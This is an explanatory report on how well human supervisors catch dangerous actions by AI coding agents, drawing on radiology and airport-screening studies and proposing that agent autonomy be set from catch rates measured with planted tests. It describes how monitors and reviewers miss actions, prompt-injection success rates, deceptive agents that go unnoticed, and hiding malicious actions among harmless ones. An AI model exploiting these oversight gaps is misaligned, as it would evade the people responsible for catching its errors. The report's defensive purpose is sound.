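Schlicker and colleagues say that experience did not affect their results, because they found the same effects of the AI's reliability after adjusting for experience. This adjustment doesn't test whether experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice, and the article gives no separate accuracy figures for students and qualified doctors. The trial also had only 11 experienced doctors, few of them likely to be heart specialists, so it could easily have missed the kind of protection that Dratsch and colleagues found.

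### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published in 2005, volunteers without special training searched images resembling X-rays of luggage for tools. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, summarise the results:

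| Share of bags containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers could look at each image for as long as they liked, so a time limit can't explain the targets they missed. Much of the effect is a change in criterion (c), as people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one. But Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, says that people also stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer, and someone who never looks at a gun can't recognise it, however suspicious they are. Some misses are slips, in which people press "no target" out of habit and realise their mistake too late.

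Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists with five to 30 years of experience. They spread the images over nine months, so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of them had cancer. The values of d' and c in the table were calculated from the published error rates.

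| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 88% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work were recognisable, since all six laboratory readers found them. The radiologists demanded more evidence at work before reporting a cancer, which explains only some of the misses. A change in criterion large enough to produce the observed fall in false alarms would have raised the miss rate from 12% to about 17%, but the rate at work was 30%. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue (d') may therefore have fallen too, though with only 50 cancers the difference could be chance. The earlier estimates of how many dangerous actions malware experts would catch assumed that d' stays the same when danger is rare, so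 they may be too optimistic.

In the laboratory, the readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. The comparison is still useful to an employer because it shows how much an announced test can overstate performance at work. The gap was 18 percentage points for these radiologists and 43 for the code reviewers who had to find a logged password. It was probably smaller for the radiologists because they don't need to be told to look for cancer when they read mammograms.

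Newly trained airport screeners show the same pattern. They searched five sets of bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Practice might explain some of the improvement. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no prevalence effect, even in novices, possibly because the task was easy.

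The rarity of each kind of danger also matters. In a phone game about airport screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A supervisor who often stops an agent from deleting the wrong files might still miss its first attempt to send out a password. Experts can even overlook something conspicuous if they aren't looking for it. Wolfe recounts that when 24 radiologists searched chest scans for signs of lung cancer, only four reported a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

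The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, which included making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of frequent targets and telling them whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

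Training can have the same drawback. Madhavan and colleagues trained some volunteers on bags that all contained a weapon and others on bags of which only 20% did, then tested both groups with unfamiliar weapons in 20% of bags. The first group found more of the weapons, but raised false alarms on 42% of the safe bags, compared with 2% for the second group. A security course that shows an agent's supervisors only attacks might likewise teach them to refuse safe actions.

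### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports artificially raise the base rate of threats that screeners see. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, in which software merges a stored X-ray of a weapon or bomb into the scan of a passenger's real bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, then gets feedback on the fictional threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that airports use the results to find screeners who miss too many threats. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners whose results fall below a minimum to take further training and pass a test before returning to work.

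The method measures catch rates during normal work, which a laboratory test can't do. Studies have found average catch rates of roughly 80% to 90%, and the rate was 88% at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues examined. But an airport would also need to know how often each screener stops harmless bags.

Evidence that the method improves detection is mostly indirect. The method makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback, both of which helped in the experiments on rare targets. However, adding common targets did not help people find other, rare ones, so projected pistols may do little to help a screener spot an unusual bomb. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. That comparison doesn't show whether test cases are better than nothing, but it is a reason to treat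 them mainly as a way to measure screeners' performance.

Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat is fictional. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images into which software had inserted a fictional threat. By their ratings, 24% of such images contain visible errors, such as a weapon that passes through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scene is implausible, for example because a gun lies on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Altogether, 34% have at least one of these problems. The share is 65% when the software puts the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it puts the threat in a bag.

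These flaws alone can't have inflated the 88% by much. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others. A bigger concern is that the stored images may not resemble what a determined attacker would try. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That is so far from the results with projected images that the two figures probably come from very different kinds of test. Screeners might also learn to look for the software's errors instead of weapons.

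### How far the findings apply to agents

Automation bias and the prevalence effect should both affect people who supervise agents. A supervisor may look less closely when an automated check raises no alert, and may miss dangerous actions more often because they are probably rare in most people's work. The findings from radiology and airport screening are a safer guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

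The benefit of experience may carry over less well. A radiologist with 15 years' experience has probably judged thousands of similar images, whereas a programmer with as much experience may have spent most of that time writing code. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that screeners need regular training to maintain their performance, and that international rules require it. The radiology results therefore support choosing supervisors who have long practice at judging agents' actions, which hardly anyone has yet, rather than just long careers.

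Radiologists also raise more false alarms than an agent's user would accept. A supervisor who had the same d' as the radiologists at work (1.37) but refused only 3% of safe actions would catch about 30% of the dangerous ones, not 70%. Radiologists and screeners can tolerate false alarms because an alarm usually leads to a closer look, such as another scan or a search of the bag by hand. A permission prompt often offers only approval or refusal. A third option, to hold the action while someone checks it, would make acting on a vague suspicion less disruptive.

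The biggest difference is that radiologists and screeners mostly judge unrelated images one at a time, while the effect of an agent's action depends on what it has already done. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent has copied the files elsewhere, but not if the copy failed ten steps earlier, and the command looks the same in both cases. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers caught more unsafe requests when the prompt showed how the earlier steps combined. Practice with single images doesn't teach someone to keep track of such a sequence. A planted test for an agent's supervisor would also have to fit the steps before it, or the supervisor might easily recognise it as a test.

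## Rules that tie autonomy to a supervisor's assumed competence

Most rules about who may supervise an AI infer a supervisor's competence from a title, a training course or a subscription plan, whereas airports test their screeners on the job with fictional weapons. The table compares four existing arrangements.

| | Trusted supervisors | Evidence of their ability | Check that they catch errors |
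|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversee high-risk AI | Competence and training, as judged by the organisation using the AI | None specified |
| Coding agents | Users on certain plans, unless an administrator decides otherwise | The plan, or the user's own judgement | None |
| Tesla, from 2021 | Owners with a high driving score | A week of driving | None, beyond warnings for inattention |
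| Utah prescribing pilot | Physicians | A medical licence | None; the AI is compared with the physician |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside this category.

In its current text, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

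The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support those people. Deployers may decide how to organise this.

Neither article specifies a test, so a deployer could meet the duty by choosing people with suitable job titles and sending them on a course, without measuring what share of the system's errors they catch. A regulator might eventually interpret "effectively" or "necessary competence" as requiring measured results, and deployers can already measure them voluntarily. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs might show how often an overseer overrode the system, but not how often an override was needed.

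Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard. A person can know that people tend to over-rely on AI and still over-rely on it, much as many developers who knew of security incidents approved actions without looking closely.

The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can exempt uses such as policing and border control. The second person can catch mistakes that the first one missed, but less often if both have had the same training.

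In 2026, the EU loosened a related duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that their staff were "AI literate", meaning they knew enough to use AI in an informed way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, requires organisations only to support the development of that literacy. They need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to its preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a particular burden for smaller ones.

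The oversight duties don't apply yet. According to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains both articles. Regulators therefore have time to explain how a deployer could show that its overseers are competent.

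### Default settings in coding agents

Claude Code's default mode depends partly on the customer's plan. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic cited the trial in which the check caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Enterprise customers and those who reach the model through a cloud service at first had to choose auto mode themselves, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change. The difference in defaults therefore reflected who manages the settings, not how skilled the users were.

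Administrators can set a default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Otherwise, users can change modes with a keyboard shortcut. The check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server, but a user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. These rules apply whether or not the user has ever recognised a dangerous command.

The new default depends less on users' competence than the old one in one respect, because it no longer relies on them to read every prompt. When someone switches the check off, the system again depends on that person's competence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

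Claude Code returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. This rule depends on the agent's record in that session, not the user's. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions in March, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 actions, so in a session that reaches the limit, the agent has probably kept trying to do something the check doesn't allow.

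If the check has misunderstood the request, returning control to the user makes sense, because the user knows what they meant. But if the agent really is acting dangerously, some of the most dangerous sessions end up with a person who may be worse than the check at recognising danger. The blocks might at least put that person on guard, which the testers in the trial were not. Anthropic hasn't published how often people in this situation catch dangerous actions.

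*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three Anthropic customers use these settings. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and, according to Anthropic, made auto mode the default for all of them. An experienced platform engineer and a new salesperson therefore start with the same setting. Garner's engineering manager says usage data give the company confidence in this arrangement. Such data can record what people approve, but someone would still have to work out which approvals were mistakes.

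Other engineers decide for themselves when to supervise more closely. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks each action by hand when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person.

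These habits are sensible because they reserve attention for actions that could do serious harm or affect other people. But they show only when engineers choose to look, not what they catch. The examples also come from Anthropic's own marketing, and in the study by Li and colleagues, people's confidence in their ability to spot AI problems poorly predicted whether they noticed them.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has several permission modes. In the tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode and more than three times as often, 19.03%, in Full Access mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the exact figures are dated. Codex doesn't appear to base the choice of mode on a user's record of catching attacks either.

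### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla measured individual drivers before giving them more automation. In September 2021, the company began offering a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to owners who had earned a favourable "Safety Score" for a week, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills*. *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving* reports that only about 2,000 drivers had access until then. The software could brake for traffic lights and decide when to change lanes, but the driver had to watch it and take over when it made a mistake.

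Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* sets out the original formula, shown here with rounded numbers:

predicted collisions = 0.683 × 1.023^W × 1.127^B × 1.020^T × 1.0014^F × 1.318^D

score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions

W is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 kilometres. B is the percentage of braking that is hard, T is the percentage of turning that is aggressive, and F is the percentage of time spent too close to the car ahead. D is 1 if Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, shut itself off because the driver wasn't paying attention, and 0 otherwise. The first line predicts collisions per 1.6 million kilometres, based on data from 9.6 billion kilometres of driving. The second line converts that prediction into a score, which is 100 if all five values are zero.

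The formula caps the first four values. The table shows how much each factor can lower a day's score when the others are perfect.

| Factor | Worst value counted | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warnings | 63.3 per 1,000 km | 49 |
| Hard braking | 7.4% | 78 |
| Aggressive turning | 17.1% | 94 |
| Forced Autopilot shutdown | Yes | 95 |
| Following too closely | 60% | 99 |

A week is too short to measure collisions directly, because even the worst drivers in the table would average fewer than three per 1.6 million kilometres. Tesla therefore measured common behaviour that predicts collisions. Someone measuring an agent's supervisor faces the same difficulty.

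Driving a car and supervising a car that drives itself are different tasks. A supervisor may do nothing for an hour, then have to notice that the car is about to turn into the wrong lane and take over in time. Someone who brakes smoothly and keeps a safe distance when driving can still lose concentration when supervising.

Tesla's formula left out almost everything that would measure how well a driver supervised Autopilot. It excluded driving on Autopilot and the three seconds after Autopilot disengaged, which are often when a supervisor corrects the car's mistake. The formula therefore gave no credit for a skilful takeover, and a late one could go without penalty if the danger passed within those three seconds.

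The forced Autopilot shutdown was the only part of the test that concerned supervision. Autopilot shut off after warning the driver three times for taking their hands off the wheel and becoming inattentive. The car detected hands through slight resistance at the wheel or the use of certain controls, so a driver could pass while daydreaming with both hands on the wheel. One shutdown lowered the score no more than braking hard 2.3% of the time, and a driver could therefore fail this part and still score 95.

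A week of good driving is some evidence about a person, and cautious drivers may also be cautious supervisors. If they are, Tesla's score would have kept out some of the people most likely to misuse the software. Tesla could have tested this by checking whether drivers with higher scores took over in time more often. The formula was fitted to collisions during ordinary driving, which doesn't establish that it predicts good takeovers.

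Teslarati reported that some cautious, arguably safe driving lowered people's scores and kept them out of the programme. Drivers who know the formula can adjust their driving to it for a week and then return to their old habits.

Tesla now presents the score as feedback for drivers and a way to lower their insurance costs, instead of a test for access. According to the company's insurance page, premiums can change with the score and, in some US states, with the share of miles that a driver leaves to the software, now called FSD (Supervised). The current version of the score, described in Tesla's *Safety Score*, measures supervision even less. It calculates the driver's own score from manual driving, plus any forced shutdowns, and gives every mile driven by the software a score of 100. A driver with a manual score of 70 who uses the software for 80% of their miles gets a combined score of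 94. That may be reasonable for an insurer if the software crashes less than people do, but the score rises with the share of miles a driver supervises, regardless of how well they supervise.

### Utah's review of AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to write new acne prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, they review the AI's decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

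The pilot also limits harm by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months, makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the system, and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to find errors even where the schedule doesn't require a check.

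The schedule reduces review as the AI builds a track record. This is a better basis for autonomy than a plan or a title, though 100 patients is a short record. Even if the reviewing physician missed nothing and found no serious errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious error, that limit falls to 0.6%.

But physicians can miss the AI's errors, and the schedule doesn't measure what share they catch. Their licence is good evidence that they know how to treat acne, but weaker evidence that they will notice when a plausible AI recommendation is wrong, as the experiments with radiologists and heart sounds suggest.

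A similar pilot in Utah, where Legion Health's AI handles requests to renew prescriptions, shows how this can distort the AI's record. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with the AI more than 98% of the time, so the AI fails if physicians disagree with it five times. For the next 1,000, physicians review the decisions afterwards and must agree more than 99% of the time, so it fails at ten disagreements. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

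An agreement rate depends on the reviewer as well as on the AI. Suppose 5% of the AI's decisions are wrong and physicians never object to a correct one. The table shows the AI's chance of passing the first stage with each of three reviewers.

| Share of errors the physician catches | Expected agreement | Chance that the AI passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 3% |
| 20% | 99% | 89% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

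The same AI almost always fails with a careful physician and usually passes with a careless one. A careless reviewer misses errors and also makes the AI more likely to gain autonomy, after which physicians will review less of its work. Automation bias would have the same effect, because a physician who defers to the AI raises the agreement rate.

Utah examines disagreements more closely in a third pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The state's medical board had worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. If the physician and the AI disagree, reviewers analyse the case further and score its risk. The AI must show consistent safety before physicians switch to reviewing its decisions after the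 fact.

Reviewing only the cases where the physician and the AI disagree helps establish who was right, but it can't reveal mistakes that both made. A second physician could review a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the first decision, which would expose some of these shared mistakes.

### The case for simple rules

Simple rules are easier to apply because a company can check a licence or a training certificate in minutes, while measuring a catch rate takes realistic test cases, known answers and someone to run the tests. The EU's reason for loosening its literacy duty applies even more strongly to testing, because a firm with five employees may struggle to organise a course, let alone a testing programme.

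These rules are also predictable. Staff know in advance who may approve an agent's actions, and nobody loses that authority because of two unlucky results. A new employee has no record of supervising agents, so even a company that wants to measure competence needs some rule for the first day.

Simple rules also require less surveillance of workers. For Tesla's score, the car recorded how its owner braked, turned and followed other vehicles. An equivalent score for people supervising agents would require a record of what they approved, what they refused and perhaps how long they took. An employer could use those records to decide pay or dismissals, as Tesla's score now affects insurance premiums. Workers who fear that might refuse too many safe actions or learn to recognise the tests.

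These arguments are strongest when little depends on the supervisor. If an agent works on copies of files that anyone can restore, a company gains little by testing its supervisor. The same is largely true if an automated check and strict access limits stop nearly all the harm, although the company would need evidence that they do.

### The case against them

Under a simple rule, a person qualifies as a supervisor by credentials, without being tested on the task. Years of experience didn't predict who found vulnerabilities in code review, and technical professionals were no better than other people at noticing a deceptive agent. Titles and qualifications can still rule out people who plainly lack the needed knowledge. A physician should review prescriptions, and someone who can't read a command shouldn't approve it. But among people who qualify, such rules barely help distinguish those who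 catch most dangerous actions from those who catch few.

A licence or training certificate stays valid even when a supervisor gets worse at the job, whether late in a long shift or after starting to approve prompts by reflex. The AI Act's oversight articles don't require anything like the retraining and retesting that many European airport screeners face when their results fall too low, even though a missed error in a high-risk system can also do serious harm.

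Assuming that a supervisor is competent does the most damage when a company uses that assumption to justify giving an agent more freedom. Suppose an agent works on copies of files, where a dangerous action costs $100 to repair. The company appoints a trained supervisor, whose certificate doesn't show what share of dangerous actions they would catch, and moves the agent to a live system, where the same action would cost $10,000. If the supervisor catches 99% of dangerous actions, the expected cost of each one stays at $100. If the supervisor does only as well as the testers in Anthropic's trial, who caught 13.6%, it rises to $8,640.

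## Setting autonomy and containment by a measured catch rate

A company could measure what share of dangerous actions a supervisor catches, then use the result to decide how freely an agent may work under that person. The scheme below combines published proposals with the evidence on supervisors and is not an existing standard.

1. Sort the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it.
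2. Measure supervisors with planted tests in each class of action that could do serious harm.
3. Set autonomy and containment from the results, so that the expected loss stays acceptable.
4. Retest regularly, and whenever the agent, the automated check or the supervisor's work changes.

### Published proposals

Most schemes for graded autonomy assess the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run with particular tools in a particular environment. The certificate could become invalid if the agent gets a new tool, but not if it gets a new supervisor. In *Soei* (2026), a coding agent earns each level with evidence about its work and loses it automatically if its results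 get worse. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) bases the level on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) let an agent earn autonomy one skill at a time. The agent is promoted if people correct its work less often than before and rarely enough overall, and if someone authorises the promotion. Few corrections can also mean that the reviewer has stopped checking, so Weber and Taneja recommend occasional planted checks to protect the agent's record from careless reviewing. They don't use these checks to decide what each reviewer may supervise.

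Research on human oversight covers the supervisor in more detail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* requires a supervisor to have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In its template, organisations describe their supervisors' competence, which they could do without testing anyone.

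The closest proposal, in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), sets one of five autonomy levels for each kind of action. The level depends on the possible harm, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly someone must decide, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem also wants companies to measure reviewers' catch rates with planted faults. Someone needs a good catch rate to count as a reviewer, but the rate doesn't change the autonomy level. In the scheme here, a higher catch rate can allow more autonomy.

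*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how many planted flaws get past both a company's AI monitors and its human reviewers, and showing governments the results. This scheme would instead use the results to set individual permissions. The paper reports that nobody has yet run, or at least published, such a test of the human reviewers.

### Sorting the agent's actions

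Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A company could use a similar scale, but should sort actions by their effects rather than by the type of command. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

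An action's reversibility class does not depend on who approves it. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), reversibility depends on the tool and on how hard it is in practice to restore what the action changed. A deleted database is just as hard to recover if an expert approved the deletion.

An undo function also helps only if someone uses it. *Shall We Approve?* tests a file system that lets an agent reverse its own changes. The agent reversed something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and 3 of those 66 ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, but a company should count an action as reversible only if a person or an automatic process is likely to notice the problem in time.

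*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also sorts actions by reversibility and impact. It warns that overly coarse categories block safe actions, while overly fine ones are hard to maintain. Four classes are enough for an illustration.

| Class of action | Example | Containment for everyone | What a high catch rate could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Editing a copy of some code | Version history | Nothing, since nobody has to approve these actions |
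| Serious harm, easy to undo | Updating a live website | Gradual release, automatic rollback | Review afterwards instead of beforehand |
| Limited harm, hard to undo | Emailing a customer | Sending delay, daily limit | A higher daily limit |
| Severe harm, hard to undo | Deleting customer records | Separate backups, no permanent access | Temporary access to one system, with backups still in place |

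### Planting the tests

A company can plant a test by showing a dangerous command in a permission prompt without letting the agent run it, as Anthropic did in its trial. Airports do something similar with fictional weapons. Pistillo and colleagues give another example, US clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

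In their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that activity and confidence were poor guides to real oversight. They conclude that a correct final result isn't enough to show it either.

If an automated check reviews actions first, the tests should be dangerous actions that the check allows, because the supervisor doesn't need to catch the ones it blocks. The check in Anthropic's trial allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. At that rate, a company would need to write about 180 tests to get 20 that the check allows.

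The company needs to measure the check and the supervisor together, because they tend to miss the same actions, as they did in the trial. Ghanem suggests a measure of this overlap for a program that writes code and its reviewer, and it works equally well for a check and a supervisor. It divides the share of dangerous actions that both miss by the product of their separate miss rates. A result of 1 means that their mistakes are independent. The trial's result of 1.10 is weak evidence that the mistakes were nearly independent, because the testers missed so many dangerous actions that it could not have exceeded 1.16. For weak supervisors, the catch rate on dangerous actions the check missed is easier to interpret.

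The tests also need answers that competent people agree on. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more, but a company should still leave out disputed cases. The remaining tests will probably be easier than real dangers, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat too high.

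A company should also test whether supervisors can stop an action. Ghanem recommends running regular drills and recording how long it takes to halt the system.

### How many tests it takes

A supervisor who catches 10 of 20 planted tests has a measured catch rate of 50%, but the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. The interval narrows slowly as more tests are added.

| Tests caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time needed at one test a week |
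|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% | 5 months |
| 25 of 50 | 37% to 63% | 1 year |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% | 2 years |
| 200 of 400 | 45% to 55% | 8 years |

These numbers are for one class of action, so a supervisor who handles three classes would need three times as many tests. A company should therefore test only the classes in which a miss would cause serious harm.

When a test is small, some supervisors will also pass by luck. Suppose 100 supervisors all have a true catch rate of 50%, and the company gives more autonomy to anyone who catches at least 14 of 20 dangerous actions. About six of them will pass by chance. If everyone takes a new test each quarter, about 21 will have passed at least once within a year.

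One remedy is to plan with the lower end of the interval, so that someone who catches 10 of 20 is assumed to catch 30%. Another is to combine a person's result with the team's average. If the team catches 30% and the company gives that average the weight of 20 tests, the estimate for someone who catches 10 of 20 is 40%. As the person takes more tests, their own results count for more.

### False alarms and the base rate

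The company must also measure false alarms, which is much easier because ordinary work is full of safe actions. If a supervisor wrongly refuses 30 of 1,000 safe actions, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 2% to 4%. The company should also plant some safe actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a folder of temporary files, since routine commands don't test whether the supervisor can tell apparent danger from real danger.

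*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. That works well for false alarms. But if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no dangerous actions, so the company needs planted tests to estimate misses.

Planted tests make danger seem more common than it is. If a supervisor reviews 10,000 actions, one of which is dangerous, adding 20 tests raises the number of apparent dangers from 1 to 21. People catch more when targets are common, so the tests may improve the performance they are meant to measure. Any improvement is good for safety while the tests continue, but the company can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same if it stops them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that supervisors probably catch a smaller share of real dangers than such tests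 suggest, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

Frequent tests can also lead people to treat every alarm as a drill. In this example, 20 out of every 21 catches would be tests for a supervisor who catches everything. The company should therefore treat every refusal as real until the supervisor has stopped and reported the action, and only then reveal whether it was a test.

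### Expected loss

The company can use the catch rate to estimate how much harm will get through:

expected loss per action = p(1 − a)(1 − h)L

Here p is the chance that an action is dangerous, a is the automated check's catch rate, h is the supervisor's catch rate on dangerous actions the check missed, and L is the loss if a dangerous action goes ahead. Dangers the supervisor notices too late to stop should not count as catches in h.

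Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, p is 1 in 10,000, and L is $100,000. On average, one action is dangerous. The values of p and L are invented, and the expert who catches 50% is hypothetical. The check's 89% catch rate and the average tester's 5.2% come from Anthropic's trial.

| Safeguards | Expected loss over 10,000 actions |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| Check alone | about $11,000 |
| Check and average tester | about $10,400 |
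| Check and expert | about $5,500 |
| Check, and containment that caps the loss at $1,000 | about $110 |
| Check, containment and expert | about $55 |

Containment reduces the loss far more than even the expert does. It would still do as well as the expert if the cap failed in almost half of cases.

The averages also don't show how uneven the losses would be. With the check alone, the company has about a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 or more. Containment matters even more than the average suggests for a small firm that couldn't survive such a loss.

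The supervisor's value depends heavily on how good the check is. An early version of the check let through 81% of unsafe actions in the deliberately confusing tasks that Ji and colleagues designed. At that rate, the expert would prevent about $40,500 of harm in this example instead of $5,500, if they still caught half of what the check missed. Containment would still reduce the loss to $810.

The table leaves out what the safeguards cost and how much useful work containment may stop the agent from doing. The formula also assumes that every dangerous action causes the same loss. If the check and the supervisor are most likely to miss the most harmful actions, the real loss will be higher than the formula estimates, which is another reason to do the calculation separately for each class.

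### Why extra prompts help weak supervisors least

The harm that an approval prompt prevents is proportional to the supervisor's catch rate, h. A company that responds to a low catch rate by making that supervisor approve more of the agent's actions is therefore adding prompts where each one prevents the least harm.

Reviewing all 10,000 actions at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. The average tester would prevent about $570 of harm in that time, or roughly $20 an hour, while the expert would prevent about $200 an hour. If a supervisor's time costs $60 an hour, they have to catch at least 15% of what the check misses for the review to pay for itself, even without counting false alarms.

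If a dangerous action could cost $1 million, even the average tester's reviews would be worth the time. But the expected loss with those reviews would still be about $104,000, so the company shouldn't assume the agent is safe enough just because reviewing its actions is worthwhile.

More prompts can also lower h. Turan simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 prompts. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, which gave it a 40% chance of approval in a system that asked about most routine actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it shows how extra prompts could backfire but doesn't measure how often they do.

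When a supervisor catches few dangerous actions, the agent therefore needs tighter containment more than the supervisor needs more approval prompts. For the few actions that still need approval, the company could send the request to someone with a higher catch rate.

### Looser containment for proven experts

Supervisors who have proved that they catch more dangerous actions can reasonably ask for looser limits on their agents, and their work may require it. An engineer repairing a live payment system can't do the whole job on an isolated copy, and Anthropic notes that giving an agent access to the network or the host computer breaks a sandbox's isolation. If the company refuses to loosen the limits, the engineer may have to make the repair by hand under time pressure, which is also risky.

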